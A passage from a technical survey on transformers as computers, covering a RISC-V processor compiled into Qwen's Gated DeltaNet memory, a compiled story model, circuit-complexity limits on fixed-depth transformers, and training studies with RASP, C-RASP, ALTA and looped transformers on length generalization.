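Its memory depends on Qwen's Gated DeltaNet layers, which make up three quarters of the model's attention layers. Each head in these layers has a fixed-size matrix as its state. At every token, the head first multiplies the matrix by a gate between 0 and 1, so that old contents fade, and then moves the value stored along one direction of the matrix towards a new value, by a fraction called the write strength. If a row holds 4 and the new value is 10, a write strength of 0.5 gives 7.

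Agrawal sets the gate and the write strength to 1 and uses keys with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. Stored values don't fade, and each write replaces exactly one row, so the state works as addressable memory. Sah's circuits use the same kind of layer but close the gate completely, which erases the state. They fetch values from up to three tokens back through a short built-in filter instead.

The processor runs as the model generates tokens. For each instruction, the model generates one token for the memory row to write, one for the value and one to end the step. The trace resembles that of Percepta's interpreter, but here a later write erases the earlier value from the state. Agrawal reports that the processor passes the official RISC-V tests and ran 18 million instructions without an error. It also runs programs in C and MicroPython.

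Qwen needed no further training to use it. The model writes a request in the tool-call format it already knows, and the processor's layers write the response. On three sets of arithmetic problems, the results were:

| Problems | Qwen alone | Qwen with a Python tool | Qwenputer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large divisions | 72.5% | 95% | 97.5% |
| Large multiplications | 55% | 100% | 97.5% |
| Longer mixed expressions | 90% | 97.5% | 100% |

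Each set has 40 questions, according to PyTorchKR's *Qwenputer, Gated DeltaNet 상태를 RAM으로 취급하여 가중치에 RISC-V CPU를 넣은 실험적 모델* (2026), a summary on a Korean developers' forum. Each question is worth 2.5 points, so the differences between the last two columns are not meaningful. The built-in processor is about as useful as an external tool for arithmetic.

Agrawal says that the model uses no external tool or runtime. This is true of the arithmetic, but a separate driver program still has to load the processor's software into the state and keep the trace tokens away from Qwen's own layers. The download page, *Qwen3.5-4B-Qwenputer*, lists 9 billion parameters for a model that started with about 4 billion. Others have tried this with different hardware. For example, dbreunig compiled the processor of the NES games console into a Qwen3.5 model in *nesformer*.

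### The price of interpretation

A processor can run any program that fits in its memory, including another neural network. QwenPU, which extends Qwenputer with a unit for vector arithmetic, runs stories260K, a tiny language model with 260,000 weights that writes children's stories. The inner model is a C program, which the processor executes one instruction at a time. Chawla and Dhiman calculate that each character of a story takes about 25,000 tokens of the host model.

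Their own system, LM², does not use the processor. They compile a story model directly into added layers, so that one pass through the host produces one character. An ordinary trained network would not stay exact in bfloat16, because its sums contain fractions and can go far beyond 256. Chawla and Dhiman therefore train a network from the start under restrictions that let bfloat16 compute it exactly. Every hidden neuron adds up integers and outputs 1 if the sum reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise, using the same pair of ReLU units as Loom's subtraction. The result is exact if neither unit outputs a number above 256. A mirrored version tests whether the sum is below the threshold, and one of the two versions always works if the largest and smallest possible sums are at most 511 apart. The first layer stays within this limit because it adds 24 table entries between −7 and 7, so its sums are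 at most 336 apart. Later layers use only the weights −1, 0 and 1, with at most 500 non-zero weights per neuron.

The network reads the last 16 characters of the story. Eight memory heads reach further back by looking up which character came next the last time the current few characters occurred. They store these records in Gated DeltaNet rows, written the same way as Qwenputer's memory.

| | QwenPU | LM² |
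|---|---|---|
| Host | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.5-0.8B |
| Weights of the story model | 260,000 | 5.7 million |
| Host tokens per character | about 25,000 | 1 |
| Story-model operations per host token | about 6 | about 1.26 million |
| Size of the combined model | 26.7 GB | 18.1 GB |
| Bits per character (lower is better) | 0.894 | 1.145 |

The last row measures how well each story model predicts unseen stories. A score of 0.894 means the model gives the correct next character a probability of about 54% on average (a geometric mean), and 1.145 corresponds to about 45%. The LM² model predicts worse despite having about 22 times as many weights. Its restricted arithmetic and short window are likely reasons, although Chawla and Dhiman did not test them separately. The comparison also slightly favors QwenPU, because 0.894 is the score of the original stories260K, while the processor runs a version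 with weights rounded to four bits.

The 25,000-fold difference in tokens does not mean an equal difference in speed, because a pass through one host takes more compute than a pass through the other. LM² grows to about 56 GB with a 4B host like QwenPU's. The ratio does show the overhead of interpretation, since an emulated processor needs a full pass to fetch and execute part of one instruction, whereas a compiled network makes a whole prediction in one pass. The processor can switch programs without changing its weights, while LM² would need a newly trained and compiled network.

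In test runs of 300 characters, LM² wrote the same text as a separate integer version of its story model. The story model's weights came from training, so a person does not have to design an exact circuit. Qwen and the compiled story model share much less than Sah's circuits share with their hosts. A flag mutes Qwen's layers on story characters, and the compiled layers output zero on ordinary text. Qwen only detects that the user wants a story and writes its opening sentence.

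## What these proofs assume and where they stop

Real language models normalise their residual stream and round their numbers, and the circuits in Granite and Qwen needed extra machinery to handle both. Most earlier proofs ignore both. They also depend on how the network changes as its inputs get longer, which can't be determined from a single working network. A memory with n cells needs addresses of log₂ n bits, which a transformer has to store somewhere. The constructions differ mainly in whether they use more coordinates, more precise numbers, more layers or more tokens.

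### Attention that picks out one position

The 2019 Turing machine construction, Percepta's interpreter and LEMA all use hard attention, and so do all three word-RAM simulations by Li and colleagues.

Giannou and colleagues use softmax and sharpen it by multiplying every score by a factor λ. In their proof, the right column scores at least 1 more than any other, so each wrong column gets at most e^−λ times as much weight. They add up these errors over a table of n columns and find that the total stays below ε if

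λ ≥ log(n³/ε),

where log is the natural logarithm. With 16 columns and ε = 0.01, n³/ε is 409,600 and λ must be at least 12.9.

| Columns | λ for ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|
| 16 | 12.9 |
| 1,024 | 25.4 |
| 1 million | 46.1 |
| 1 billion | 66.8 |

Each doubling of the table adds about 2.1 to the required λ. This growth is slow, but for any fixed λ the bound covers only tables up to some maximum size. Errors can also build up from pass to pass. The binary machines remove them by rounding, but the matrix machines can't because they hold real numbers. If a computation takes T passes, each pass may contribute only ε/T to the error, so a million passes add another 13.8 to the required λ.

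The bound is sufficient but looser than necessary. Turkcan sets λ to 10 in Loom, which has 1,024 columns, and adds a layer that corrects small errors. Because the columns' binary labels are written in ±1 form, the correct column's score is at least 2 higher than any other's, and only ten of the other 1,023 columns come that close. At λ = 10, each of those ten gets about two billionths of the correct column's weight.

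Other ways of writing addresses make neighbouring addresses much harder to distinguish. Li and colleagues use four-coordinate vectors in their fixed-width networks, and the dot product of the vectors for 999 and 1,000 falls short of 1 by only about 5 × 10⁻¹³. Hard attention can still separate them, but softmax would need a λ of around 10¹³. If scores are rounded to 32 bits, neighbouring addresses become indistinguishable somewhere between address 60 and address 69.

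Brösamle and Eckstein (2026), in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, object that converting older hard-attention proofs to softmax would require unrealistically large weights, because the gap between the best attention score and the next shrinks as the context grows. Their own networks keep every value in the residual stream at −1, 0 or 1, which keeps the gaps wide. By their calculation, bfloat16 is precise enough for these networks up to contexts of about 10³⁸ tokens.

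### Precision, width and depth

Constructions that avoid precise numbers need more of some other resource. Brösamle and Eckstein compare several ways to simulate a Turing machine for t steps by generating tokens. The table shows how each requirement grows with t, ignoring constant factors. The first two rows are 2024 constructions, one by William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal and the other by Li, Liu, Zhou and Ma.

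| Construction | Attention | Layers | Width | Precision | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merrill and Sabharwal, 2024 | hard | fixed | fixed | log t | t |
| Li, Liu, Zhou and Ma, 2024 | softmax | fixed | log t | fixed | t log t |
| Jiang and colleagues | softmax | fixed | fixed | t | exponential in t |
| Brösamle and Eckstein | softmax | log t | log t | log log t | t |

Merrill and Sabharwal's network stores a position in one precise number, so the same weights work at every length. Theorists call such a construction uniform. If the width grows with length instead, longer computations need more weights, and the proof describes a family of networks, one for each maximum length.

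The looped machines also need more width for more memory. Each extra address bit adds nine rows to Loom, so it has 146 rows for 512 columns, 155 for 1,024 and 164 for 2,048. Giannou and colleagues note that more precise numbers could replace the extra rows in their design. For the word-RAM, Li and colleagues offer a fixed-precision network whose width grows with the square of log n, and fixed-width versions that need precision that grows with log n.

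This growth is mild at ordinary sizes, and nine more rows is a small addition for twice the memory. But the growth matters when someone cites a proof as evidence that one particular model, with fixed weights, can run programs of any length.

### Positions and element-wise functions

Most constructions also choose their position vectors to suit the proof. Giannou and colleagues give each column a binary label. Brösamle and Eckstein do the same, and show that the rotary encodings in current models can supply these labels. The 2024 construction by Li, Liu, Zhou and Ma needs position vectors designed for the specific problem, which makes its number of parameters grow faster than t.

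RASP assumes that a single element-wise operation can compute any function, no matter how wide a feed-forward block that would take. Jiang and colleagues make a narrower assumption, that some feed-forward units can jump straight from 0 to 1 at a threshold. A combination of ReLU units rises along a slope instead. For any fixed input length, the slope can be made steep enough to replace the jump. But as the input gets longer, one extra symbol changes an average by less and less, so no single slope is steep enough for every length.

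### The ceiling on a single pass

Even with all these allowances, a transformer that applies a fixed number of layers once can't compute everything. Theorists describe the limit with the circuit class TC⁰, which contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve, with one circuit for each input length. Fixed depth means that the number of gates a signal passes through doesn't grow with the input length n. The total number of gates may grow polynomially, for example as n² or n³. Besides "and", "or" and "not", the circuits have threshold gates, which take any number of inputs and output 1 if enough of them are 1.

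Merrill and Sabharwal proved in 2023 that a fixed-depth transformer stays within TC⁰ if its numbers have on the order of log n bits, where n is the input length. Threshold circuits can add, multiply and divide numbers in constant depth, which covers what attention and feed-forward blocks do, so each layer adds only constant depth to the circuit.

This limit probably rules out some simple programs. Suppose five variables hold different values, and each line swaps two of them, as in `a, b = b, a`. There are only 120 possible arrangements, so a machine with 120 states can track the program by reading one line at a time. But a fixed-depth transformer probably can't name the final value of `a` in one pass for programs of every length. This problem is among the hardest in NC¹, the class for circuits whose gates have at most two inputs and whose depth grows with log n. If TC⁰ contained it, the two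 classes would be equal, and most complexity theorists believe they are not.

Constant-depth threshold circuits can simulate some finite-state processes. Parity has two states, and a circuit can compute it by counting the ones. A circuit can also track swaps among four variables by breaking them down into a few rounds of counting, but this decomposition doesn't exist for five variables.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) show in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* that a fixed-depth transformer stays in TC⁰ even if its width grows polynomially with the input length n. It also stays there if it can generate on the order of log n tokens before answering.

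### Raising the ceiling with loops or tokens

The same number of loops is enough to track the swaps. A looped network can combine each pair of neighbouring lines into one rearrangement, then combine those results in pairs until one remains. Eight lines take three rounds and 1,024 lines take ten. Merrill and Sabharwal prove that a network with eight repeated layers and nine final ones can track any finite-state process this way if it runs the repeated layers log₂ n times, rounded up. For 1,024 lines, it applies 89 layers but needs weights for only 17. Their proof uses averaging hard attention and lets each layer choose which coordinates to normalise. The position vectors only have to distinguish the first position from the rest.

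A network with different weights in every layer needs fewer layers, 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5. By this formula, 32 layers are enough for 64 lines, and 80 layers are enough for 262,144. (Merrill and Sabharwal give 107 and 440,000 because they don't round up the logarithm.) The ceiling concerns programs of unlimited length, so in principle it doesn't prevent an 80-layer language model from tracking the state of an ordinary program in one pass.

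Looping also helps with following chains of assignments. This is a case of graph connectivity, the problem of deciding whether a path leads from one node to another. Merrill and Sabharwal's network first records which nodes are directly connected. In each round it joins paths that meet, which doubles the length it can cover. It uses 17 initial layers, two layers per round, and one final layer.

The layer count understates the computation required, because the network also needs n³ blank tokens as working space for a graph of n nodes. Merrill and Sabharwal say a 32-layer model could handle 128 nodes, which would take about two million blank tokens. They put the limit for 80 layers at 2.1 billion nodes, which would take about 10²⁸.

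A network can also get past the limit by generating enough tokens. To track the swaps, it can write the current arrangement after each line, so that each new token depends only on the previous token and the next line. This takes n tokens, while the loop takes log₂ n rounds.

A logarithmic number of loops still isn't enough for a general interpreter. Some problems that an ordinary computer solves quickly, such as finding the output of a logic circuit, appear to need many steps in sequence. Log-depth transformers can't solve them unless every efficiently solvable problem also has a fast parallel solution, which theorists doubt as well. Loom avoids this limit by looping once per instruction, and the trace-writing machines do so by generating at least one token per step.

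### Softmax and constant size

Every proof of Turing completeness before that of Jiang and colleagues used hard attention. Hard attention was difficult to avoid because finding the symbol under the Turing machine's head requires a lookup that stays exact however long the trace becomes. Jiang and colleagues avoid the lookup by simulating a counter machine, which is related to the Minsky machine used in the SUBLEQ proof.

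Each generated token names a step of the machine, such as "add 1 to x" or "subtract 1 from x". The value of x is the number of additions so far minus the number of subtractions. Softmax suits this because a head that attends equally to all positions computes the fraction of tokens of each kind. The network can then test whether x is zero just by comparing the fraction of additions with the fraction of subtractions.

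Networks that only count ignore the order of their input, so they can't recognise palindromes, even if they generate tokens. Jiang and colleagues add a relative position encoding, a fixed rule that raises the attention score for certain pairs of positions. This lets the network turn the input string into a single number for the counter machine to work on. In the proof, they also multiply attention scores by log n, where n is the sequence length, so softmax gets sharper as the sequence grows.

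This method is extremely slow. A counter machine that stores 20 bits of tape as one number may have to count to a million to read a single bit, and each count uses a token. The result settles whether softmax transformers can compute every computable function, but no practical system would work this way.

Jiang and colleagues also prove a form of length generalization. If an idealised learner sees all inputs up to some sufficient length, it learns a network that is correct at every length. But this learner always finds the network that best fits the data while keeping a measure of complexity low, which gradient descent is not guaranteed to do.

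According to Turkcan, Li and Wang proved in 2025 that transformers with a constant number of parameters are Turing-complete. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, adds that the weights can have constant precision. Jiang and colleagues list Li and Wang's proof among those that use hard attention.

A network of constant size can manage unlimited memory, but that memory has to be in the context, which grows while the network stays the same. A short vector of low-precision numbers can't hold a long address, but a machine can be universal without addresses. For example, it can treat its tokens as a queue, reading the oldest one and adding new ones at the end.

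### From "can" to "does"

A trained model that computes the same function as one of these constructions may have quite different weights. Some of the differences are trivial, since reordering the eight hidden units of a feed-forward block gives 40,320 versions of the same calculation. Others reflect a different method. For example, Loom subtracts without storing a negated number, so a researcher who knew only how the SUBLEQ machine subtracts might search Loom for one, find none and wrongly conclude that it doesn't subtract.

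Some features of a construction exist only to simplify the proof. For example, Giannou and colleagues keep position labels in separate rows, instead of adding them to the token vectors as ordinary transformers do, because this makes the argument cleaner. They also caution that real models get their weights quite differently, and they advise against relying too heavily on the comparison with a processor.

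More realistic assumptions don't close the gap between what transformers can compute and what they learn. Brösamle and Eckstein prove that a low-precision softmax transformer can recognise any regular language, which means it can track any finite-state process up to a given length. They also note that transformers are hard to train on such tasks, so their result still overestimates what the models learn.

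Musat's theorem gives only a limited connection between the two questions. Training usually includes weight decay, which keeps the weights small, and Musat studies how small they can be when a looped transformer with constant-precision weights and hard attention computes a given function. If the shortest program for the function has K bits, the minimum is asymptotically K/log₂ K, in units of the smallest possible non-zero weight. For a million-bit program, this is about 50,000. The network with the smallest weights is therefore about as compact as the shortest program. But the theorem describes only the global optimum, and training may stop elsewhere. Even a network at the optimum need not follow the steps of any program a person would write.

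The best reason to treat the theory as evidence about trained models is that its impossibility proofs apply to them too. If TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, a fixed-depth model that seems to track five swapped variables at every length must be generating intermediate tokens, exploiting some regularity in the test programs, or failing on programs longer than those tested. Limits on precision can also rule out mechanisms. For example, a model with 32-bit attention scores can't be using Li and colleagues' four-coordinate vectors to find a thousand separate addresses.

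This argument is weaker for a single model with a fixed context window, because such a model has only finitely many possible inputs and any function on a finite set is in TC⁰. Explicit layer counts are more useful here. A construction shows that some number of layers is enough for a task, so it can refute the claim that a model of that depth is too shallow, but it doesn't show that a smaller model would fail.

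Comparing layer counts can also test whether a trained network uses a particular construction. When Merrill and Sabharwal trained ordinary transformers on a task much like the swaps, the depth needed grew by 4.8 layers for each doubling of the length, close to the 4 their construction needs. This fits the idea that the networks combine rearrangements in rounds. But their fitted line implies that a 24-layer network handles about 310 steps with at least 95% accuracy, while their construction handles only 16 steps with 24 layers. The trained networks therefore can't be following the construction layer by layer.

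## Training experiments: whether learning finds the same programs

If a RASP program solves a task with two layers and one head, researchers can train a transformer of that size and see whether it also solves the task, and whether it does so in the same way. In 2021, Weiss and colleagues did this for eight tasks, training four transformers per task with the same number of layers and heads as the RASP program. The training data were 50,000 random sequences of up to 100 symbols. They then trained smaller networks on seven of the tasks.

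### Accuracy at the size RASP predicts

The table gives average accuracy on new sequences. A dash marks a network that would have no layers or no heads.

| Task | RASP size (layers, heads) | At that size | One layer fewer | One layer fewer, twice the heads | One head fewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse | 2, 1 | 99.9% | 23.1% | 41.2% | – |
| Sort | 2, 1 | 99.8% | 99.0% | 99.9% | – |
| Check one type of bracket | 2, 1 | 99.3% | 96.9% | 96.4% | – |
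| Check two types of bracket | 3, 1 | 99.7% | 98.8% | 94.1% | – |
| Count each letter, without § | 1, 2 | 99.9% | – | – | 91.9% |
| Count the equally frequent letters | 2, 2 | 99.0% | 40.5% | 83.5% | 73.5% |
| List letters by frequency | 3, 2 | 93.9% | 84.0% | 90.2% | 92.1% |

(The program for two types of bracket uses an extra operation that picks the best-scoring position, which saves a layer.)

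Nearly all the networks of the predicted size succeeded, which supports RASP's sizes as upper bounds. Some of the bounds are also tight. For example, a network trained on reversal performs much worse without its second layer, even with twice as many heads.

Performance on sorting hardly drops, because the one-layer networks use a different method. Their attention is nearly uniform, which is enough to count how often each of the 100 possible symbols occurs. The counts then determine the output at each position. For "cab", the counts are one a, one b and one c, so the second output is b. This is a bucket sort, and it depends on the small set of symbols in the training data. The RASP program compares symbols with each other and doesn't need that restriction.

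Weiss and colleagues also compared the trained attention patterns with the programs. In the network that counts letters in strings starting with §, the head's pattern closely matches the program's. The reversal network matches only partly. Its second-layer head attends to the opposite end of the string, as it should. But the RASP program finds the length by attending evenly to every position, while the trained first-layer head puts more weight on the last one. The index of the last position already gives the length, so the network may have learned an easier way to get it.

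Transformers can also learn to follow a program more closely if they are trained to match its attention patterns. For three of the harder tasks, Weiss and colleagues penalized the networks during training when their attention differed from the program's. All three networks reached at least 99% accuracy with attention patterns like the program's. For listing letters by frequency, the best accuracy rose from 96.0% to 99.9%, although these networks also trained for 250 passes over the data instead of 100.

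### Longer inputs as a test

All these test sequences had the same range of lengths as the training data. A program for reversing strings works at any length, so a stronger test is whether a trained network can reverse strings longer than any it was trained on.

Zavoral, Variš and Bojar (2024), in *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability*, trained transformers close to RASP's minimum sizes to copy strings of a's and b's, swap the two letters, or reverse the string. The training strings had 31 to 40 letters in one set of experiments and 21 to 30 in another. On longer strings, the error rate quickly approached 100%. The copying and swapping networks usually wrote a correct beginning and then stopped too early. They often handled shorter strings correctly, but the reversal networks failed on those too. However, the reversal networks had only one layer, while RASP needs two, and the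 narrow range of training lengths did little to push the networks toward a general method.

Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, had already found tasks on which transformers do generalise to longer inputs. They proposed a way to predict these tasks using RASP-L ("learnable RASP"), a version of RASP for decoders that leaves out operations a transformer can represent but would struggle to learn. All values are small integers. A program can compare two positions or move to the next or previous one, but it can't do other arithmetic with positions. This rules out the usual program for reversal, which computes `length - 1 - indices`. Its one addition to RASP is that attention can return the smallest or largest selected value as well as the average.

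Zhou and colleagues conjectured that a transformer is likely to generalise to longer inputs if a short RASP-L program solves the task at every length. The training data must also be varied enough to rule out even shorter programs that work only on the training lengths. They tested seven tasks, training on every length from 1 up to a maximum and counting an answer as correct only if every symbol was right:

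| Task | Short RASP-L program? | Result on longer inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Count up from one number to another | Yes | Nearly perfect at length 150 after training up to 60 |
| Find the most frequent symbol | Yes | Median of 50% at length 60 after training up to only 10 |
| Copy a string without repeated symbols | Yes | Perfect at length 50 after training up to 40 |
| Sort | Yes | Strong at length 50 after training up to 35 |
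| Copy a string of two symbols | No | Fails |
| Add decimal numbers | No | No better than chance once inputs are 5 tokens longer |
| Parity | No | No better than chance once inputs are 5 tokens longer |

The two copying tasks differ only slightly, in whether symbols can repeat, but this affects which methods work. If no symbol repeats, the network can find the symbol it just wrote in the original string and copy the next one. In a string such as "abaab", each letter occurs more than once, so the network has to keep track of exact positions instead.

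Zhou and colleagues then changed the format of the failed tasks so that short RASP-L programs could solve them. For parity, they labelled each bit with a letter and had the network write down the running parity at each 1. For the bits 00110, labelled a to e, the output is "+ c − d +", where + means even and − means odd. Each new symbol depends on a single lookup and the previous result. Most networks trained on more than 35 bits solved 50-bit inputs perfectly.

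For addition, they labelled the digits and had the network write the answer backwards, so that each carry came from the digit just written. Most networks trained on more than 40 digits could then add 50-digit numbers perfectly, even when a carry ran through the whole sum, as in 381 + 619. With the answer in the normal order, the networks failed on such sums until the training data included more long carries. Writing down intermediate steps can make results worse, as it did for finding the most frequent symbol when the format seemed natural to people but needed a longer RASP-L program.

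These interventions are better evidence than the original list of tasks, because the conjecture predicted their effects. But the conjecture is about behaviour, and Zhou and colleagues don't claim that trained weights resemble a compiled program. They did find some signs that the counting network uses the algorithm they expected. It is also hard to prove that a task has no short RASP-L program, because they did not define the language completely.

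### Programs that only count

C-RASP, which Andy Yang and David Chiang introduced in 2024, has a complete definition. A C-RASP program computes true-or-false values and counts at each position. It can test which symbol is there, combine tests with "and" and "not", count the earlier positions that pass a test, add or subtract counts, and compare them. It can't fetch a value from a chosen position. This program checks brackets of one type:

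```
opened  = number of "(" so far
closed  = number of ")" so far
bad     = opened < closed
n_bad   = number of bad positions so far
valid   = (n_bad == 0) and (opened == closed)
```

For "())(", `opened` is (1, 1, 1, 2) and `closed` is (0, 1, 2, 2). `closed` exceeds `opened` at the third position, so the program rejects the string even though the final counts are equal. The program works on strings of any length.

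Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, extended C-RASP so that programs can restrict a count to a fixed nearby distance, such as the previous symbol, and use repeating position patterns, such as whether a position is even. They proved that an idealised learner generalises to longer inputs on any task that has such a program. For each context size n, the learner picks a transformer that is nearly the simplest of those that give the right answer on every input up to length n/2. The measure of simplicity includes the number of layers and heads, the size and precision of the weights, and how much attention depends on distant positions. Once n is large enough, the chosen transformer is correct on all inputs up to length n.

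The proof works because the complexity limit leaves only finitely many candidate algorithms. Each wrong algorithm fails on some input, and the learner rules it out when it eventually encounters that input. As in the similar result by Jiang and colleagues, this learner is much stronger than real training. The theorem also gives no bound on how large n must be.

Parity has no C-RASP program, even with the extra position information. Huang and colleagues prove the same for adding long numbers and for copying arbitrary strings. In the idealised transformers behind their theorem, the first half of a 2N-symbol input can affect the second half only through a summary whose length grows with log N. A summary of that length can hold counts but not the N arbitrary bits that copying requires.

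One of the impossible tasks amounts to reading a memory cell. The input is a string of the letters a, b and e, and the task is to decide whether the last letter other than e is a b. Here a and b stand for values written to the cell, and e means "do nothing". Transformers that run programs by writing traces do this kind of lookup constantly, using hard attention to find the latest write. Ordinary transformers trained on the task failed on longer inputs. Brösamle's LEMA networks, which did generalise to much longer inputs, have this kind of lookup built into their architecture.

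Huang and colleagues tested their predictions on eight algorithmic tasks and 17 simple languages, with training inputs of up to 50 symbols and test inputs of 101 to 150. They found C-RASP programs for 13 of the languages and proved that the other four have none. The networks generalised to the longer inputs on the 13 languages with programs but not on the other four. The results for the algorithmic tasks also matched the predictions. However, they chose the training settings partly by checking performance on inputs of up to 100 symbols.

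Since then, C-RASP has become the standard tool for studying what decoder transformers with softmax attention can do, according to *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026). An extension called C\*-RASP, introduced by Sarrof and colleagues in 2026, has a similar guarantee for an idealised learner. So the link between short programs and length generalization has held up well. Zhou and colleagues suggested that the link exists because transformers tend to learn the shortest program that fits the training data, but experiments on parity show that this explanation has less support.

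### Shortcuts instead of steps

The obvious way to compute parity is to read the bits in order and flip a stored value at every 1. Parity is therefore a finite-state process, or finite automaton. In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) studied whether transformers learn such step-by-step procedures or find shortcuts, which they define as solutions whose number of layers grows more slowly than the number of steps.

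Shortcuts always exist, because a network can combine neighbouring steps in pairs, as in the looped construction for tracking swapped variables. For many automata, a fixed number of layers is enough for inputs of any length. Liu and colleagues prove this by using an algebraic theorem from 1965 to break automata into counters and simple memories.

"Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata" reports experiments that trained transformers of 1 to 16 layers to simulate 19 automata on random sequences of 100 symbols. For every automaton, the best network got more than 99% of new sequences of this kind right. Since these networks had far fewer layers than the automata had steps, they must have learned shortcuts. Memorisation can't explain the results, because training covered at most a million of the at least 2¹⁰⁰ possible sequences. But training was unstable, and the figures are for the best of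 20 runs.

For one automaton, which moves left or right along a line with a wall at each end, the trained network's attention also resembled a construction from the paper's proofs. The constructed network works out the current location by finding the last time the automaton was at a wall, and some trained heads attended to exactly those moments. Liu and colleagues don't claim that the trained networks as a whole match their constructions.

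The parity networks did worse when the share of ones differed from the 50% in the training data, and when a sequence contained an unusual number of ones. They probably counted the ones and then used a learned table to decide whether the total was odd, so they failed on totals that were rare or absent in training. They also failed on longer sequences. LSTMs, an older type of network that processes one symbol at a time, made no errors in any of these tests, and neither did a transformer that wrote out each intermediate state and gave more weight to recent positions.

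### Three programs for parity

*ALTA*, published by Peter Shaw and colleagues in 2024, lets researchers compare such results with specific programs. An ALTA program has variables at each position, attention heads that copy variables between positions, and a list of rules for updating the variables. A rule might be "if the left neighbour is finished and its parity is 1, flip this position's parity". The program compiles to a single layer, which the network repeats until a chosen variable signals it to stop. ALTA can therefore express loops, including a SUBLEQ interpreter that takes three layers per instruction instead of the nine in Giannou and colleagues' design. However, this interpreter needs a much wider feed-forward block. The block's size grows with the cube of the number of values a memory cell can hold, so eight-bit numbers would require roughly 17 million rules.

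Shaw and colleagues wrote three programs for parity. One works from left to right, using relative positions to find each bit's left neighbour. For the input 101 it runs as follows, with a star for each finished position:

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1\* | 0 | 1 |
| After layer 1 | 1\* | 1\* | 1 |
| After layer 2 | 1\* | 1\* | 0\* |

The last position now holds the answer, 0, because the input has an even number of ones. Another version of this program looks up each neighbour by its absolute position. The third program counts all the ones with a single attention head, then looks up whether the total is odd or even.

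All three programs are correct when compiled. To see which of them a network can learn, Shaw and colleagues trained on inputs of up to 20 bits and tested on up to 40. In some experiments, they ran a program on the training inputs, recorded its variables at each step, and trained the feed-forward block to reproduce each update. In others, they trained whole transformers using only the final answers.

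| Training | Up to 20 bits | More than 20 bits | More than 20 ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| On each step, relative positions | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| On each step, absolute positions | 100% | 52% | 51% |
| On each step, count and look up | 100% | 78% | 50% |
| On answers only, eight kinds of network | 100% | 49–65% | 48–52% |

Guessing gives about 50%. Training on a program's steps is therefore not enough if longer inputs need something that never occurs in training. For the version with absolute positions, training never includes position 21, and for the counting version, it never includes working out whether 21 is odd. The version with relative positions has only seven rules, and short inputs use all of them.

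Shaw and colleagues also prove that if the training data never use a rule, only the penalty on large weights determines the corresponding weights. They further prove that if every rule and condition is necessary to explain the training data, the compiled feed-forward weights are a local optimum in the limited sense that slightly changing any one of them makes the fit worse, though training could still end up with different weights.

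The networks trained only on answers behaved as if they counted. Those with relative positions could solve some longer inputs, but only those with at most about 20 ones. Several of the networks could have run the step-by-step program. One of these repeated the same layer 40 times and used relative positions, but it got only 54% of the longer inputs right. This agrees with what Liu and colleagues found for parity.

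Only part of the gap between the two kinds of training is due to the intermediate steps. In the step-by-step experiments, the compiler supplied the attention weights and the way the network stores its variables, so training only had to find the feed-forward block, while the other networks had to learn everything.

The results also suggest that training doesn't simply tend to find short programs. Ordinary training led to behaviour that looks like counting, which needs 31 rules for inputs of up to 20 bits, even though the relative-position program needs only seven. Shaw and colleagues note that counting needs the fewest layers, so training may tend to find shallow programs rather than short ones. This doesn't contradict Zhou and colleagues' predictions about parity, because RASP-L has no loops and can't express the seven-rule program.

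Training also fell short on SCAN, a test in which a network translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. An ALTA program solves every example, but it needs up to 512 layers. Trained transformers with up to 256 layers in the encoder and 256 in the decoder generalised poorly, and adding layers didn't help.

### Training the loop itself

A network with enough layers won't necessarily learn a step-by-step method, but training can encourage it to. In *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization*, Fan, Du and colleagues (2024) studied tasks that become easy if a network can repeat a RASP-L program a number of times that depends on the input's length. Copying n symbols takes n repetitions of a one-position shift. Parity also takes n repetitions, each of which performs a shift and updates the running result.

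Adding two n-bit numbers takes n + 1 repetitions. Each one adds the bits without carrying, finds the carries, and lines them up for the next round. To add 3 and 1 in binary:

| | Partial sum | Carries |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 011 | 001 |
| After round 1 | 010 | 010 |
| After round 2 | 000 | 100 |
| After round 3 | 100 | 000 |

The result is 100, which is binary for 4. Every round applies the same rule, so a network that learns the rule can add longer numbers by running more rounds.

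Fan and colleagues trained looped transformers on copying, parity and binary addition. The training data gave the answer and the number of rounds, but not the intermediate results. The network had to give the right answer to a five-bit parity problem after five rounds, and to a six-bit problem after six. Because the same layers have to work for both, training favours a step that the network can reuse. The network also added the original input back in at every round to avoid losing information.

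At test time, the looped networks ran for more rounds on longer inputs, and they generalised significantly better than the baselines. They either ran for the correct number of rounds, which was given to them, or stopped where the output was most confident. So training without intermediate results can produce a solution that works at new lengths, even on parity. The main difference from Shaw and colleagues' repeated layers seems to be that the number of rounds matched the length of the input, although the two studies also used different architectures.

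The number of rounds is still a substantial hint, because providing it requires knowing roughly how the algorithm works. Good results on longer inputs also don't prove that each round performs the shift and update in the hand-written program, because another repeated step could have the same effect.

### Learning instructions exactly

A processor has to get every bit right, because one error can send a program to the wrong instruction. The austegard.com network that learned from traces did not meet this standard, because its additions were unreliable. In *Learning to Add, Multiply, and Execute Algorithmic Instructions Exactly with Neural Networks*, Back de Luca, Giapitzakis and Fountoulakis (2025) prove that, under certain conditions, neural networks can learn four tasks exactly: rearranging bits, addition, multiplication and an instruction called "subtract and branch if negative" (SBN).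 SBN is closely related to SUBLEQ and can also perform any computation if memory is unlimited.

As in a looped transformer, the network computes one small step and receives the result as its next input. The state is a list of bits divided into small blocks. Each training example is a rule that specifies the output when a certain block contains a certain pattern. When several blocks match rules, the outputs of those rules combine to form the next state. For addition, some blocks hold the bits of the two numbers and others hold carries, and the steps alternate between adding bits and moving carries. Adding two ten-bit numbers takes at most 20 steps. The network needs 40 training examples for this, although there are about a million pairs of ten-bit numbers.

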